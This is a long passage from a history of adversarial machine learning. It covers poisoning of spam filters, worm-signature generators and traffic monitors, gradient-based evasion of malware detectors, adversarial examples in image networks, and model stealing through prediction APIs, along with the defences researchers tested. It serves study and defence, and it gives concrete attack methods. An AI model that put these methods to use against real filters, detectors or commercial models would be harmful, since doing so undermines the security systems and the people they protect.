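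To mislead the Bayes signatures, an attacker takes a string that occurs in 5% to 20% of legitimate requests, such as the name of a browser version, and puts many overlapping pieces of it in the decoys. Each piece becomes a token with its own weight, so a legitimate request that contains the whole string scores for all the pieces at once. In one test with a single decoy per copy of the worm, the highest threshold that still caught the worm also blocked 11.7% of legitimate requests.

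The researchers tested the attack on their own version of Polygraph because its code wasn't public. With one decoy per worm copy (50% noise), all three types of signature failed together in 44% of runs in one experiment and 20% in another. With two decoys, the figures were 62% and 85%. With one decoy, a defender who used all three types would still have had a useful signature in more than half of the runs.

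Newsome and colleagues argued that defenders could prevent this attack by monitoring the vulnerable software as it ran and labelling traffic as malicious only if it took control of the program. Perdisci and colleagues had left such monitoring out of their study because, they said, it was largely limited to worms that attack applications and didn't work against those that attack the operating system. Monitoring used only for labelling would also not stop red herrings, because the samples in that attack really are worms. To stop those, the defender has to analyse which bytes cause the exploit and ignore the rest.

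The allergy attack, devised by Chung and Mok, does not require a worm. Barreno and colleagues describe how it works against Autograph, which identifies infected computers by their habit of scanning the network and then derives blocking rules from their traffic. The attacker scans the network so that Autograph classes his computer as infected. He then sends requests that resemble legitimate traffic to a particular service, and Autograph produces a rule that blocks the service's real users.

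### Dictionary attacks on SpamBayes

SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, relied entirely on learned scores. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker could make it useless by contributing 1% of its training messages. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically on all the mail it receives. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the header, and all his messages enter the training set correctly labelled as spam.

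SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 (legitimate) to 1 (spam). Apart from a correction that pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, this is

score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. The filter combines the scores of the most telling words in a message and labels it spam, legitimate or unsure.

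Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word occurs in five legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. The attacker then sends 100 messages containing the word. It now occurs in 100 of 5,100 spam messages, or 1.96%, against 0.1% of legitimate ones, and its score rises to 0.95. The same attack hardly changes the score of a common word. If a word occurs in half of the legitimate messages and 30% of the spam, its score rises only from 0.375 to 0.386. The attack therefore mainly affects rare words, such as names and technical terms, which were often the best evidence that a message was legitimate.

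The words in an attack message don't interfere with each other's effects, so adding words never weakens the attack, and the best message would contain every possible word. Nelson and colleagues simulated this ideal attack and tested two practical versions, one with a dictionary of 98,568 English words and one with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list includes slang and common misspellings that the dictionary lacks.

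The researchers used the TREC 2005 corpus of 92,189 emails (52,790 spam and 39,399 legitimate), which is based on mail from the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. With 101 attack messages added, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The ideal attack quickly made it label all legitimate mail as spam. A user who can't trust the filter will probably switch it off, and the spammer's advertisements then reach the inbox.

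Kearns and Li had shown that a learner can hold its error to about 4% at this level of corruption if one of its candidate rules is correct. The corruption was well below the level that makes failure unavoidable, so SpamBayes failed because of how it counts words.

The 1% figure also understates the attacker's contribution, because each attack message contains a whole dictionary. Just 204 of them held over six times as many words as the original 10,000 messages. A limit on message length would stop this version of the attack. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to such checks but didn't test this.

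Stern, Mason and Shepherd had already tried this kind of attack in 2004, according to Graham-Cumming. They added common English words to a filter's spam, and the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested treating guessable words as neutral, which is harder when an attacker sends the whole dictionary.

Users can also poison a filter by correcting its mistakes. POPFile counted every repetition of a word, so Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, got spam past it by repeating one innocent word a thousand times. When the user marked the message as spam, POPFile added a thousand to that word's spam count. In another test, they sent three spam messages padded with three common words, each repeated a thousand times. After the user reclassified all three messages as spam,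 POPFile blocked a harmless email that contained those words. The simple remedy is to limit how often a word counts within one message.

### Focused attacks

An attacker who wants to block a particular message needs to know only the words it is likely to contain. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who tries to block rival bids by sending the customer spam that mentions the competitors' names, products and employees.

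They tested this focused attack on an inbox of 5,000 messages, using 300 attack messages and 20 randomly chosen targets. When the attacker had a 30% chance of guessing each word in the target, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

Partial knowledge is enough because the words the attacker guesses rise sharply in score, as in the example above. The words he misses now occur in a smaller share of the spam, so their scores fall slightly, but far too little to offset the rise.

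The focused attack is also harder to notice than a dictionary attack. Its messages are short, the filter works normally for all other mail, and the victim may never learn that the targeted message is missing.

### Rejecting harmful training messages

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each new message before the filter learns from it. RONI trains one filter on a small set of messages and another on the same set plus the new message, then compares their accuracy on a set of labelled messages. If the new message causes substantially more errors, RONI discards it. The training sets have to be small because one message among 10,000 would make no visible difference.

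In the first test, RONI trained on only 20 messages at a time and checked the result on 50 others. Every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those values separated the two kinds of message perfectly.

Barreno and colleagues repeated the test in 2010 with training and test sets of 100 messages each. They rejected a message if its effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median for ordinary mail. The table shows how much legitimate mail SpamBayes classified correctly when attack messages made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000. For the focused attacks, it shows how often SpamBayes classified the target correctly.

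| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| All possible words | 4.6% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Focused, half the words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all words guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI rejected every dictionary message, but it rejected only 7% of focused messages when the attacker guessed a tenth of the target email's words, and 25% when he guessed them all. It catches dictionary messages because they damage the classification of mail in general, which shows up in any test set. It can miss a focused message, which damages the classification of one future email, because the test set may contain nothing like that email. RONI measures average accuracy, so it has the same weakness as the PAC definition of error.

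The defence has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. It rejected about 3% of ordinary messages, and the share of legitimate mail classified correctly fell from 97% to 95%. But the share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some ordinary messages impair the filter in the same way as attack messages. Training took about a hundred times as long. RONI may also reject the first examples of a new type because they differ from earlier spam, which would slow the filter's adaptation to new spam.

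Nelson and colleagues tried another defence, which resets the filter's thresholds after each round of training. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so it may change the scores without changing their order. With the new thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox, so the user still had to sort it.

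### Slow poisoning of traffic monitors

Rubinstein, Nelson, Huang and colleagues (2009) pointed out that if a detector learns what normal network traffic looks like, an attacker has a reason to change that traffic before attacking. They studied a monitor for backbone networks, the main lines that carry traffic between cities. It measures the volume of traffic on every link and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which the measurements vary most. The monitor treats variation along these directions as normal and raises an alarm when a measurement lies far from them. A flood of traffic intended to knock out a server would normally trigger the alarm.

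An attacker planning such a flood can first send bursts of useless traffic, called chaff, along the same route. The bursts add variation in that direction, so PCA includes the direction among the normal ones, and the monitor is more likely to miss the flood.

If he adds all the chaff at once, he needs a lot of it, and the operators may notice. In the slow version, called the Boiling Frog attack, he starts with very little and adds more each time the monitor retrains. A much simpler monitor might raise an alarm when traffic exceeds the previous week's average by 20%. An attacker who increases the traffic by 10% a week would more than double it in eight weeks without setting off the alarm. As with the hypersphere, an attacker achieves more with the same effort if he can wait for the detector to retrain.

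Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, draws on robust statistics. Ordinary PCA measures variation by the variance, which a few extreme values can inflate without limit. ANTIDOTE instead chooses its directions using a measure of spread based on medians, and it sets its alarm threshold by a method suited to data with more extreme values. Poisoning distorted its model much less than ordinary PCA's, and ANTIDOTE kept a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. This protection depends on the attacker adding chaff to fewer than half of the measurements, the median's breakdown point.

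### Did spammers do any of this?

The researchers carried out all these attacks themselves, and there was little sign that criminals were doing the same. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that spammers' known attacks on working filters tended to be evasion. They studied poisoning partly because they thought it potentially more harmful. Attacks on worm-signature generators were hypothetical because, according to Newsome and colleagues, nobody had yet deployed such a system widely in 2006.

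Graham-Cumming concluded in the same year that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". His own experiment supports this. He flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained a single invented word, to dilute the statistics for real spam words. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages through. But he reached this conclusion before the SpamBayes experiments, which needed only about 100 messages.

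A dictionary attack is still a poor investment for a spammer. He pays to send the messages, but if the victim gives up on the filter, every other spammer benefits too. Newsome and colleagues likewise thought that tailoring an attack to one person's mail could succeed but wouldn't be profitable. Some poisoning may have happened by accident, since much spam already contained random words to get past filters, and users who marked it as spam were training their filters on those words.

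The lack of reports is weaker evidence about focused attacks. A business has a clear motive to block a rival's bid and needs only one victim, who would have little reason to suspect that the filter had been trained to hide the bid.

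## Attacks computed by gradient, 2012–2014

The attacks on Polygraph and SpamBayes each depended on someone finding a weakness in one learner. From 2012, researchers computed attacks instead, by writing the attacker's aim as a formula and having a computer improve the attack in small steps. The same procedure worked on many kinds of classifier, including the neural networks that were then becoming good at recognising images.

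### Following the gradient

The gradient of a classifier's score lists, for each feature, how fast the score changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. To lower the score, an attacker moves the input a small step against the gradient, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. For the small spam filter in the first section, the gradient is the list of weights, so it is the same for every message. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so there is no fixed list of good words. But the attacker can still compute the gradient at any input if the score is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope almost everywhere.

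In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. The detector used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples of either class. A plain SVM is linear, but theirs had a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that allows curved boundaries. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they supposed that the nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, points out that the attack suited linear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov later used a gradient attack and found that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too.

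### Choosing the worst training point

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov looked for the single training example that would do an SVM the most harm. The attacker fixes the label y_c of his example and then has to solve a problem with two levels:

choose x_c to maximise L(f), where f = the SVM trained on the training set plus (x_c, y_c)

L(f) measures how badly f does on a separate validation set. It is the sum of max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) over the validation examples, with labels y of +1 or −1. An example far enough on the correct side of the boundary adds nothing, and one on the wrong side adds more the further it lies from the boundary. The attacker uses this sum instead of the number of errors because the number of errors changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

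The attack point affects L only through training. To find the gradient by trial, an attacker with a 784-pixel image would have to change each pixel slightly in turn and retrain the SVM 784 times for each step.

Biggio and his co-authors avoided this by using the conditions that any trained SVM satisfies. The same idea works for a simpler learner that returns the mean w of n numbers, so that Σ(xᵢ − w) = 0. If the attacker raises one number by a small amount d, w must rise by d/n to bring the sum back to zero, so he knows the effect without computing the mean again. In an SVM, certain training examples lie exactly on the edge of the margin, the gap on either side of the boundary. They must still lie there after the attack point changes slightly and the SVM is retrained. This requirement gives a set of linear equations whose solution is the resulting change in the trained SVM. The chain rule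 then gives the effect on L.

The attack copies a training example from one class and labels it as the other. It then moves the copy a small step along the gradient, updates the SVM and repeats until L stops rising. The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while the same examples remain on the edge of the margin. The attack can stop at a local maximum that is not the best overall, although in a two-dimensional test, where the researchers could plot the error for every possible position, it ended at a good local maximum.

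They also tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. They trained linear SVMs on 100 images to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0, and tested them on about 2,000 images of each digit. In the runs they show, a single attack image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A mislabelled image that the attack had not yet altered did much less damage. In one example, the attack straightened the bottom of a 7 labelled as a 1, which made the digit look more like a 1. Adding more attack images raised the error rate steadily, though the results varied a lot between runs because the data sets were small.

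The attacker in these tests knows the whole training set and chooses the label of his example. If he didn't have the training set, he could practise on similar data. Control over the label is harder to get, and the attacks on SpamBayes didn't need it. This attack also requires an updated model after every step, and *Wild Patterns* describes this approach as impractical for deep neural networks.

### Evading a malware detector

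Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, applied gradients to a classifier that had finished training. Let g(x) be its score, with malicious inputs above zero. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker solves

minimise g(x), subject to: d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the distance between the two inputs and d_max is the most he can change. The spammer of Dalvi and colleagues looked for the cheapest change that would cross the boundary. This attacker uses his whole allowance to get as far past the boundary as he can, because a defender can catch an input that barely passes by adjusting the threshold slightly.

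Following the gradient of g alone can lead to a part of the feature space that contains no training examples. The score there may be flat, so the attack stops, or it may have little to do with how the real target behaves. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate examples xᵢ. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ and falls towards zero with distance, h sets how quickly it falls, and λ sets the weight of the term. The term draws the attack towards inputs that look legitimate, and the researchers called it the mimicry component after the earlier attacks on intrusion detectors. When they altered a handwritten 3 so that a classifier labelled it a 7, the resulting image looked only faintly like a 7 without this term and like a mixture of the two digits with it.

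They compared two attackers. One knew the features and the trained classifier perfectly. The other knew the features and the type of classifier, but not its training data or weights. He collected examples similar to the training data, had the target classifier label them, trained a copy on those labels and computed his attack on the copy, which researchers call a surrogate.

The main test used 500 malicious PDF files and 500 harmless ones, half of them for training. Each feature counted how often one of about 100 keywords occurred in the file's internal structure. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, but appending new ones is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. The number of keywords he could add, d_max, went up to 50. The researchers set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files.

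The linear SVM missed nearly every malicious file after 5 to 10 keyword additions. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword weighted most strongly toward benign until it reached the maximum count allowed for that keyword. Lowd and Meek had recommended the same strategy against linear filters in 2005.

The SVM with an RBF kernel resisted somewhat better. Neural networks seemed much more robust at first, but only because their scores were so flat far from the boundary that the first attack could not start on many of the files. The mimicry term gave the attack a direction to move in, and the networks then missed far more malware.

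The attacker's limited knowledge did little to protect the detectors. Attacks computed on a surrogate trained on only 100 files succeeded almost as often as attacks computed on the target itself.

### Changes too small to see

A neural network passes its input through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Training relies on backpropagation, which uses the chain rule to compute how the network's loss changes with each weight. The same calculation gives how the loss changes with each pixel of the input, so anyone who can train a network can also compute attacks on it.

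In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what deep networks, those with many layers, had learned, and did not have an attacker in mind. One of their methods was to look for the smallest change to an image that would make a network classify it differently. According to *Wild Patterns*, they expected to see changes in the background or in the shape of the object, but the changes were almost invisible.

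For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r that would

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to: f(x + r) = l, with every pixel still between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The problem generally can't be solved exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the label l, and adjusted the weighting until the network's output changed to l.

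Szegedy and colleagues succeeded with every image they tried, on every network. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all the altered images "ostrich". The average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. They called these altered inputs adversarial examples.

Random changes did far less harm than computed ones. About half of the handwritten digits still got the right label with noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. Computed changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced the accuracy to zero. Kearns and Li had found a similar gap between chosen and random errors in training data.

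Adversarial examples also transferred, meaning that images altered to fool one network often fooled another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves with no image in common, and trained networks on each. They computed adversarial examples for a network trained on the first half, then tried them on two others. They also tried enlarged versions of the same changes:

| Network tested | Error with the smallest change that works | Error with the change enlarged |
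|---|---|---|
| Different design, same half of the data | 26.2% | 98% |
| Same design, other half of the data | 5.9% | 43% |

Random noise as large as the enlarged changes caused errors of less than 3%. The smallest changes transferred rather poorly to the network trained on other data, but somewhat larger changes transferred much better.

These results were hard to reconcile with the networks' accuracy, because the digit networks misclassified only about 2% of ordinary test images, yet every image had a misclassified one close by. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers. There are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, but a point chosen at random is almost never rational.

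"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also calculates how much AlexNet could magnify a change to its input. The upper limits for its eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A product that high allows for adversarial examples, which a low one would have ruled out, but it doesn't prove that they exist or explain why they transfer.

### The linear explanation

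In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers, and that a linear classifier with many inputs is vulnerable because small changes to each input can add up to a large change in its output. They rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the input space.

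Suppose that a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs whose weights have an average size of 0.1. An attacker shifts every input by 0.05, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift moves the score by 0.005 on average, and all of them push in the same direction, so the score rises by

0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5

On the log-odds scale of the small spam filter, this takes an input from odds of 12 to 1 against a class to odds of 12 to 1 in favour of it. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.1 and the shifts are in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.05 × 0.1 × √1,000, or 0.16. With ten inputs, even the best attack would move it by just 0.05. In general, n inputs with an average weight of m and a maximum shift of ε give a change of εmn, which grows with n provided that m doesn't shrink as inputs are added.

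The attacker here changes every feature by an amount that would be negligible on its own, whereas a spammer who adds good words changes a few features completely.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks were close enough to linear for the same calculation to work, since designers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. If J is the loss for the correct label, their fast gradient sign method changes the image by

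η = ε · sign(gradient of J with respect to the image)

Every pixel moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. This takes one gradient computation per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem for each one.

With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can easily see a shift of this size but can still read the digits. On small colour photographs, ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87%. For one larger photograph, an ε of 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, was enough to change the classification.

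The success of such a crude method is evidence that networks are roughly linear near ordinary images. It also suggested why attacks transfer. If the direction of the change matters rather than the exact point, and different networks learn similar weights from the same task, then a direction that fools one network should fool others. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the maxout network was compared with an RBF network, a much less linear model, the figure was 54.3%. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would give 11%. The researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis didn't account for every shared mistake.

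"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) also used the fast gradient sign method as a defence. In adversarial training, the network learns from a mixture of ordinary images and adversarial examples recomputed as the network changes. This reduced the error rate on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more.

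### Explanations since 2014

Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested it directly. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each. The paper reported that an image and its fast gradient sign version usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. It concluded that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That seems right for the strict version, in which the network is linear around each image. But the output can stay nearly linear along a path that crosses many regions if their slopes are similar, so the result leaves room for the weaker claim that many small changes add up.

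The linear argument also doesn't explain why training produces such fragile weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the fragile patterns are real and help the network to classify ordinary images. They scale each feature f to have an average of zero, and write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change δ:

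useful: average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robust: average of [the lowest y·f(x + δ) the attacker can achieve] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature can be useful without being robust, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of 1,000 independent inputs averages +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A single input is almost useless for telling the classes apart. The sum of all 1,000 averages +50 or −50, with a standard deviation of about 32, so its sign gives the right class 94% of the time. If an attacker shifts every input by 0.1 towards the wrong class, the sign is right only 6% of the time. A learner trained for accuracy should use this sum, but the sum is easy to attack because it is linear and the small shifts add up.

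Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building two new training sets. For one, they kept only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images, without adversarial examples, produced a network that was accurate on normal test images and fairly resistant to attack.

For the other, they took an image of, say, a dog, altered it slightly so that a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did the same throughout the training set, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still did well on normal, correctly labelled ones, so it must have learned something true about cats from changes that people can't see. This is strong evidence that useful, non-robust features exist. It also offers another reason why attacks transfer between networks, since different networks are likely to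 learn the same features.

It doesn't prove that all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite a construction by Nakkiran that exploits no such features. Some adversarial images are also meaningful to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels a computer would give such images and did well above chance on most of them.

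*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then have to share directions, so activating one also slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs, few features are active and this interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features so that their effects on a chosen feature add up, as the 1,000 small shifts did.

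Gorton and Lewis trained small artificial models that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. In general, models with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, ResNet18, they could show only that adversarial training reduced superposition, which they measured indirectly, because no method exists for varying superposition in real networks. They regard superposition as at least one cause of vulnerability and possibly the main one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports evidence that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

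The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) found in similar small models that adversarial training makes a model drop its non-robust features. The model then has fewer features to represent, so it needs less superposition. Elimadi still describes the origins of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

### The dispute over priority

Many papers date the subject from Szegedy and colleagues. *Wild Patterns* calls this a misconception and starts the history with the spam-filter work of 2004. Biggio, who co-wrote it, has a stake in the question because he led the work on both gradient attacks described above. But the record supports much of its case. The 2013 evasion paper already included gradient attacks on nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, and attacks computed on a surrogate model. Later researchers reinvented several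 of these methods for deep learning. Neither Szegedy and colleagues nor Goodfellow and colleagues cite any of the earlier work on spam filters or malware detectors.

Other researchers credit Szegedy and colleagues with a separate discovery. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, names their paper as the first to observe that a network can misclassify an image that looks identical to one it classifies correctly. It was surprising that highly accurate vision networks failed on changes people couldn't see, and that the same images fooled networks of other designs trained on other data. Nobody in 2004 had been surprised that a spammer could get past a filter by adding dozens of words.

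The 2013 evasion paper doesn't quite contain this result. Its test on handwritten digits used a linear SVM, and nonlinear classifiers appear only in its PDF test, although *Wild Patterns* says it had the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear classifiers. The 2013 paper measured transfer only between a classifier and a copy of the same type.

*Wild Patterns* itself describes a "parallel discovery" from different premises, and says that Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2013 paper on neural networks, has explained it the same way. This seems the fairest description, since the security researchers were first to study evasion and compute it by gradient, and Szegedy and colleagues found that accurate image classifiers fail on imperceptible changes.

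### From the attacker's cost to a distance limit

The different starting points led to different threat models:

| Work | What the attacker does | What restrains him |
|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | Finds the cheapest change that gets through | Money, or sales lost by a less clear message |
| Lowd and Meek, 2005 | Finds a nearly cheapest message by queries | A cost function that represents his preferences |
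| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Lowers the score as far as possible within d_max | The effort or cost of altering the sample |
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Finds the smallest change that alters the label | Nothing; size measures how visible the change is |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Raises the loss with a change of at most ε per pixel | The precision of the image |

Biggio and colleagues limited the attacker's changes by a distance meant to represent his effort. For a spam filter, this might be the number of words he can alter before the message loses its meaning. Goodfellow and colleagues instead based their limit on what a classifier should ignore. Digital images often store each pixel in 256 levels and discard anything finer. Even with no attacker, a sensible classifier shouldn't react to differences too small to be stored, so it should give the same answer whenever no pixel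 changes by more than some small ε.

The distance limit made experiments much easier to compare, because researchers could test any two image classifiers at the same ε without guessing what an attacker would gain or lose. But *Wild Patterns* objects to judging security by the smallest change that works. That measure is useful for studying how sensitive a network is, but a real attacker would use the full change allowed to make the error as certain as possible. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting the classifier's accuracy as the allowed change increases, using the strongest available attack at each size.

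A distance measure that suits images can be wrong for other inputs. A spammer's changes can be visible as long as the reader still understands the offer. In the PDF test, the attacker could add the same keyword many times but couldn't remove any keywords. A small limit on the change to each feature, like the one used for pixels, would have ruled out his easiest attack and allowed removals that might corrupt the file.

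## What the attacker knows, and how defences were tested, 2014–2026

An attacker with white-box access knows a model's internals, and one who has a neural network's weights can compute its gradient for any input. By 2016, however, many companies kept their models on their own servers, where customers could only send inputs and receive answers. Researchers call this black-box access.

### Stealing a model through its answers

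Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that the commercial prediction services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned a confidence value with each label, the probability that the model assigned to its answer. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability, these values are enough to recover the whole model.

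If w is the list of weights and β the starting term, the confidence for an input x is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

and taking the log-odds undoes the formula:

ln [p / (1 − p)] = w·x + β

Each query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough.

The small spam filter from the first section has five weights and a starting term. If it returned probabilities, an attacker could first send an empty message. The filter would return 50%, which means the starting term is zero. A message containing only "free" would get 88.1%, which is a log-odds of 2.0, the weight of that word. Four more queries would reveal the other weights. Lowd and Meek's algorithm used eleven queries on the same filter and recovered none of its weights, because it received only a pass or block result for each message.

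Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regression models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service. Copying a larger model on Amazon, trained to recognise handwritten digits, took 650 queries and 70 seconds. They had trained all the target models themselves, in their own accounts.

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of questions, and inputs that end up at different points in the tree often get different confidence values. An attacker can therefore copy the tree without solving an equation, by changing one feature at a time and using the confidence values to see when the input takes another path. Copying two trees on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. Copying small neural networks took 5,410 queries on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 99.9% of inputs.

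An attacker may steal a model to avoid paying for each query, to study a detector at leisure before evading it, or to recover the training data. An earlier attack on a face recogniser would have needed about 800,000 queries to reconstruct the faces of the 40 people in its training set. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries and then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy.

One defence against copying is to return only the label. To get around it, Tramèr and colleagues extended Lowd and Meek's line search to other kinds of model. Their copies still matched the originals on over 99% of possible inputs, but making them took up to 100 times as many queries.

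### Attacking a substitute

An attacker who only wants to cause errors can work with a rough copy of the target model. The surrogate attacks of 2013 used one, but the attacker needed a collection of examples similar to the victim's training data. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that about a hundred examples were enough, even if the target returned only labels.

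Their attacker collects a few inputs of the right kind, has the target label them and trains a substitute network on the answers. He then makes a new input from each old one:

new input = x + λ · sign(gradient of the substitute's score for x's label)

Here λ is the step size. The gradient gives the direction in which the substitute's answer changes fastest, and the attacker most needs the target's labels there. He has the target label the new inputs, retrains the substitute on the enlarged set and repeats. (Querying the target with random noise didn't work, probably because noise looks nothing like real inputs.) Finally, he computes adversarial examples on the substitute and sends them to the target.

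The first target was a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on 50,000 images. One of the researchers drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad, and six rounds of the procedure expanded them to 6,400 queries. The resulting substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with 95% for the target. Even so, MetaMind's model misclassified 79% of the altered images. The figure was 84% when the starting set was 150 test images from the MNIST collection.

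The substitute therefore doesn't need to be accurate, as long as its boundary runs in roughly the same directions as the target's. The kind of model also matters little. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to any type of classifier. With a logistic regression substitute trained on 800 queries, 96% of altered digits were misclassified by a model on Amazon and 89% by one on Google.

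These query counts look tiny beside those of 2005:

| Attack | What the target reveals | What the attacker gets | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowd and Meek, 2005 | Label | One disguised spam message | 9,000 to 261,000 (medians) |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | Label | A substitute for attacking any number of images | 800 to 6,400 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2016 | Confidence value | A copy of a simple linear model | 41 on average |
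| Tramèr and colleagues, 2016 | Confidence value | A copy of a model on Amazon or BigML | 650 to 4,013 |

The two attacks aren't directly comparable. Lowd and Meek's filters had almost 290,000 features, and their spammer wanted to change as few words as possible. The attack on digits could shift every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, a change that is easy to see, and any wrong digit counted as a success.

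Much of the difference comes from what information the target returns. If the Hotmail filters had returned precise confidence values, a spammer could have learned the weight of every word in a 23,000-word dictionary by sending one message and then resending it with each word added or removed in turn. That would have taken 23,001 queries, far fewer than it typically took to disguise a single message with the same dictionary, and he could have used the weights in all his later messages.

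### A threat model for the whole system

The Berkeley group had discussed what an attacker might know but did not make it an axis of its taxonomy. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the field, sorted attacks by the attacker's knowledge as well as by timing and goal.

| Question | Berkeley taxonomy | 2016 survey |
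|---|---|---|
| When does the attacker act? | Causative or exploratory | Training or inference |
| What does he know? | Discussed separately | White-box or black-box, with or without training data |
| What does he want? | Integrity or availability violations, with privacy added in 2011 | Integrity, availability, confidentiality or privacy violations |
| How specific is he? | One input, or any of many | Any wrong answer, or one chosen wrong answer |

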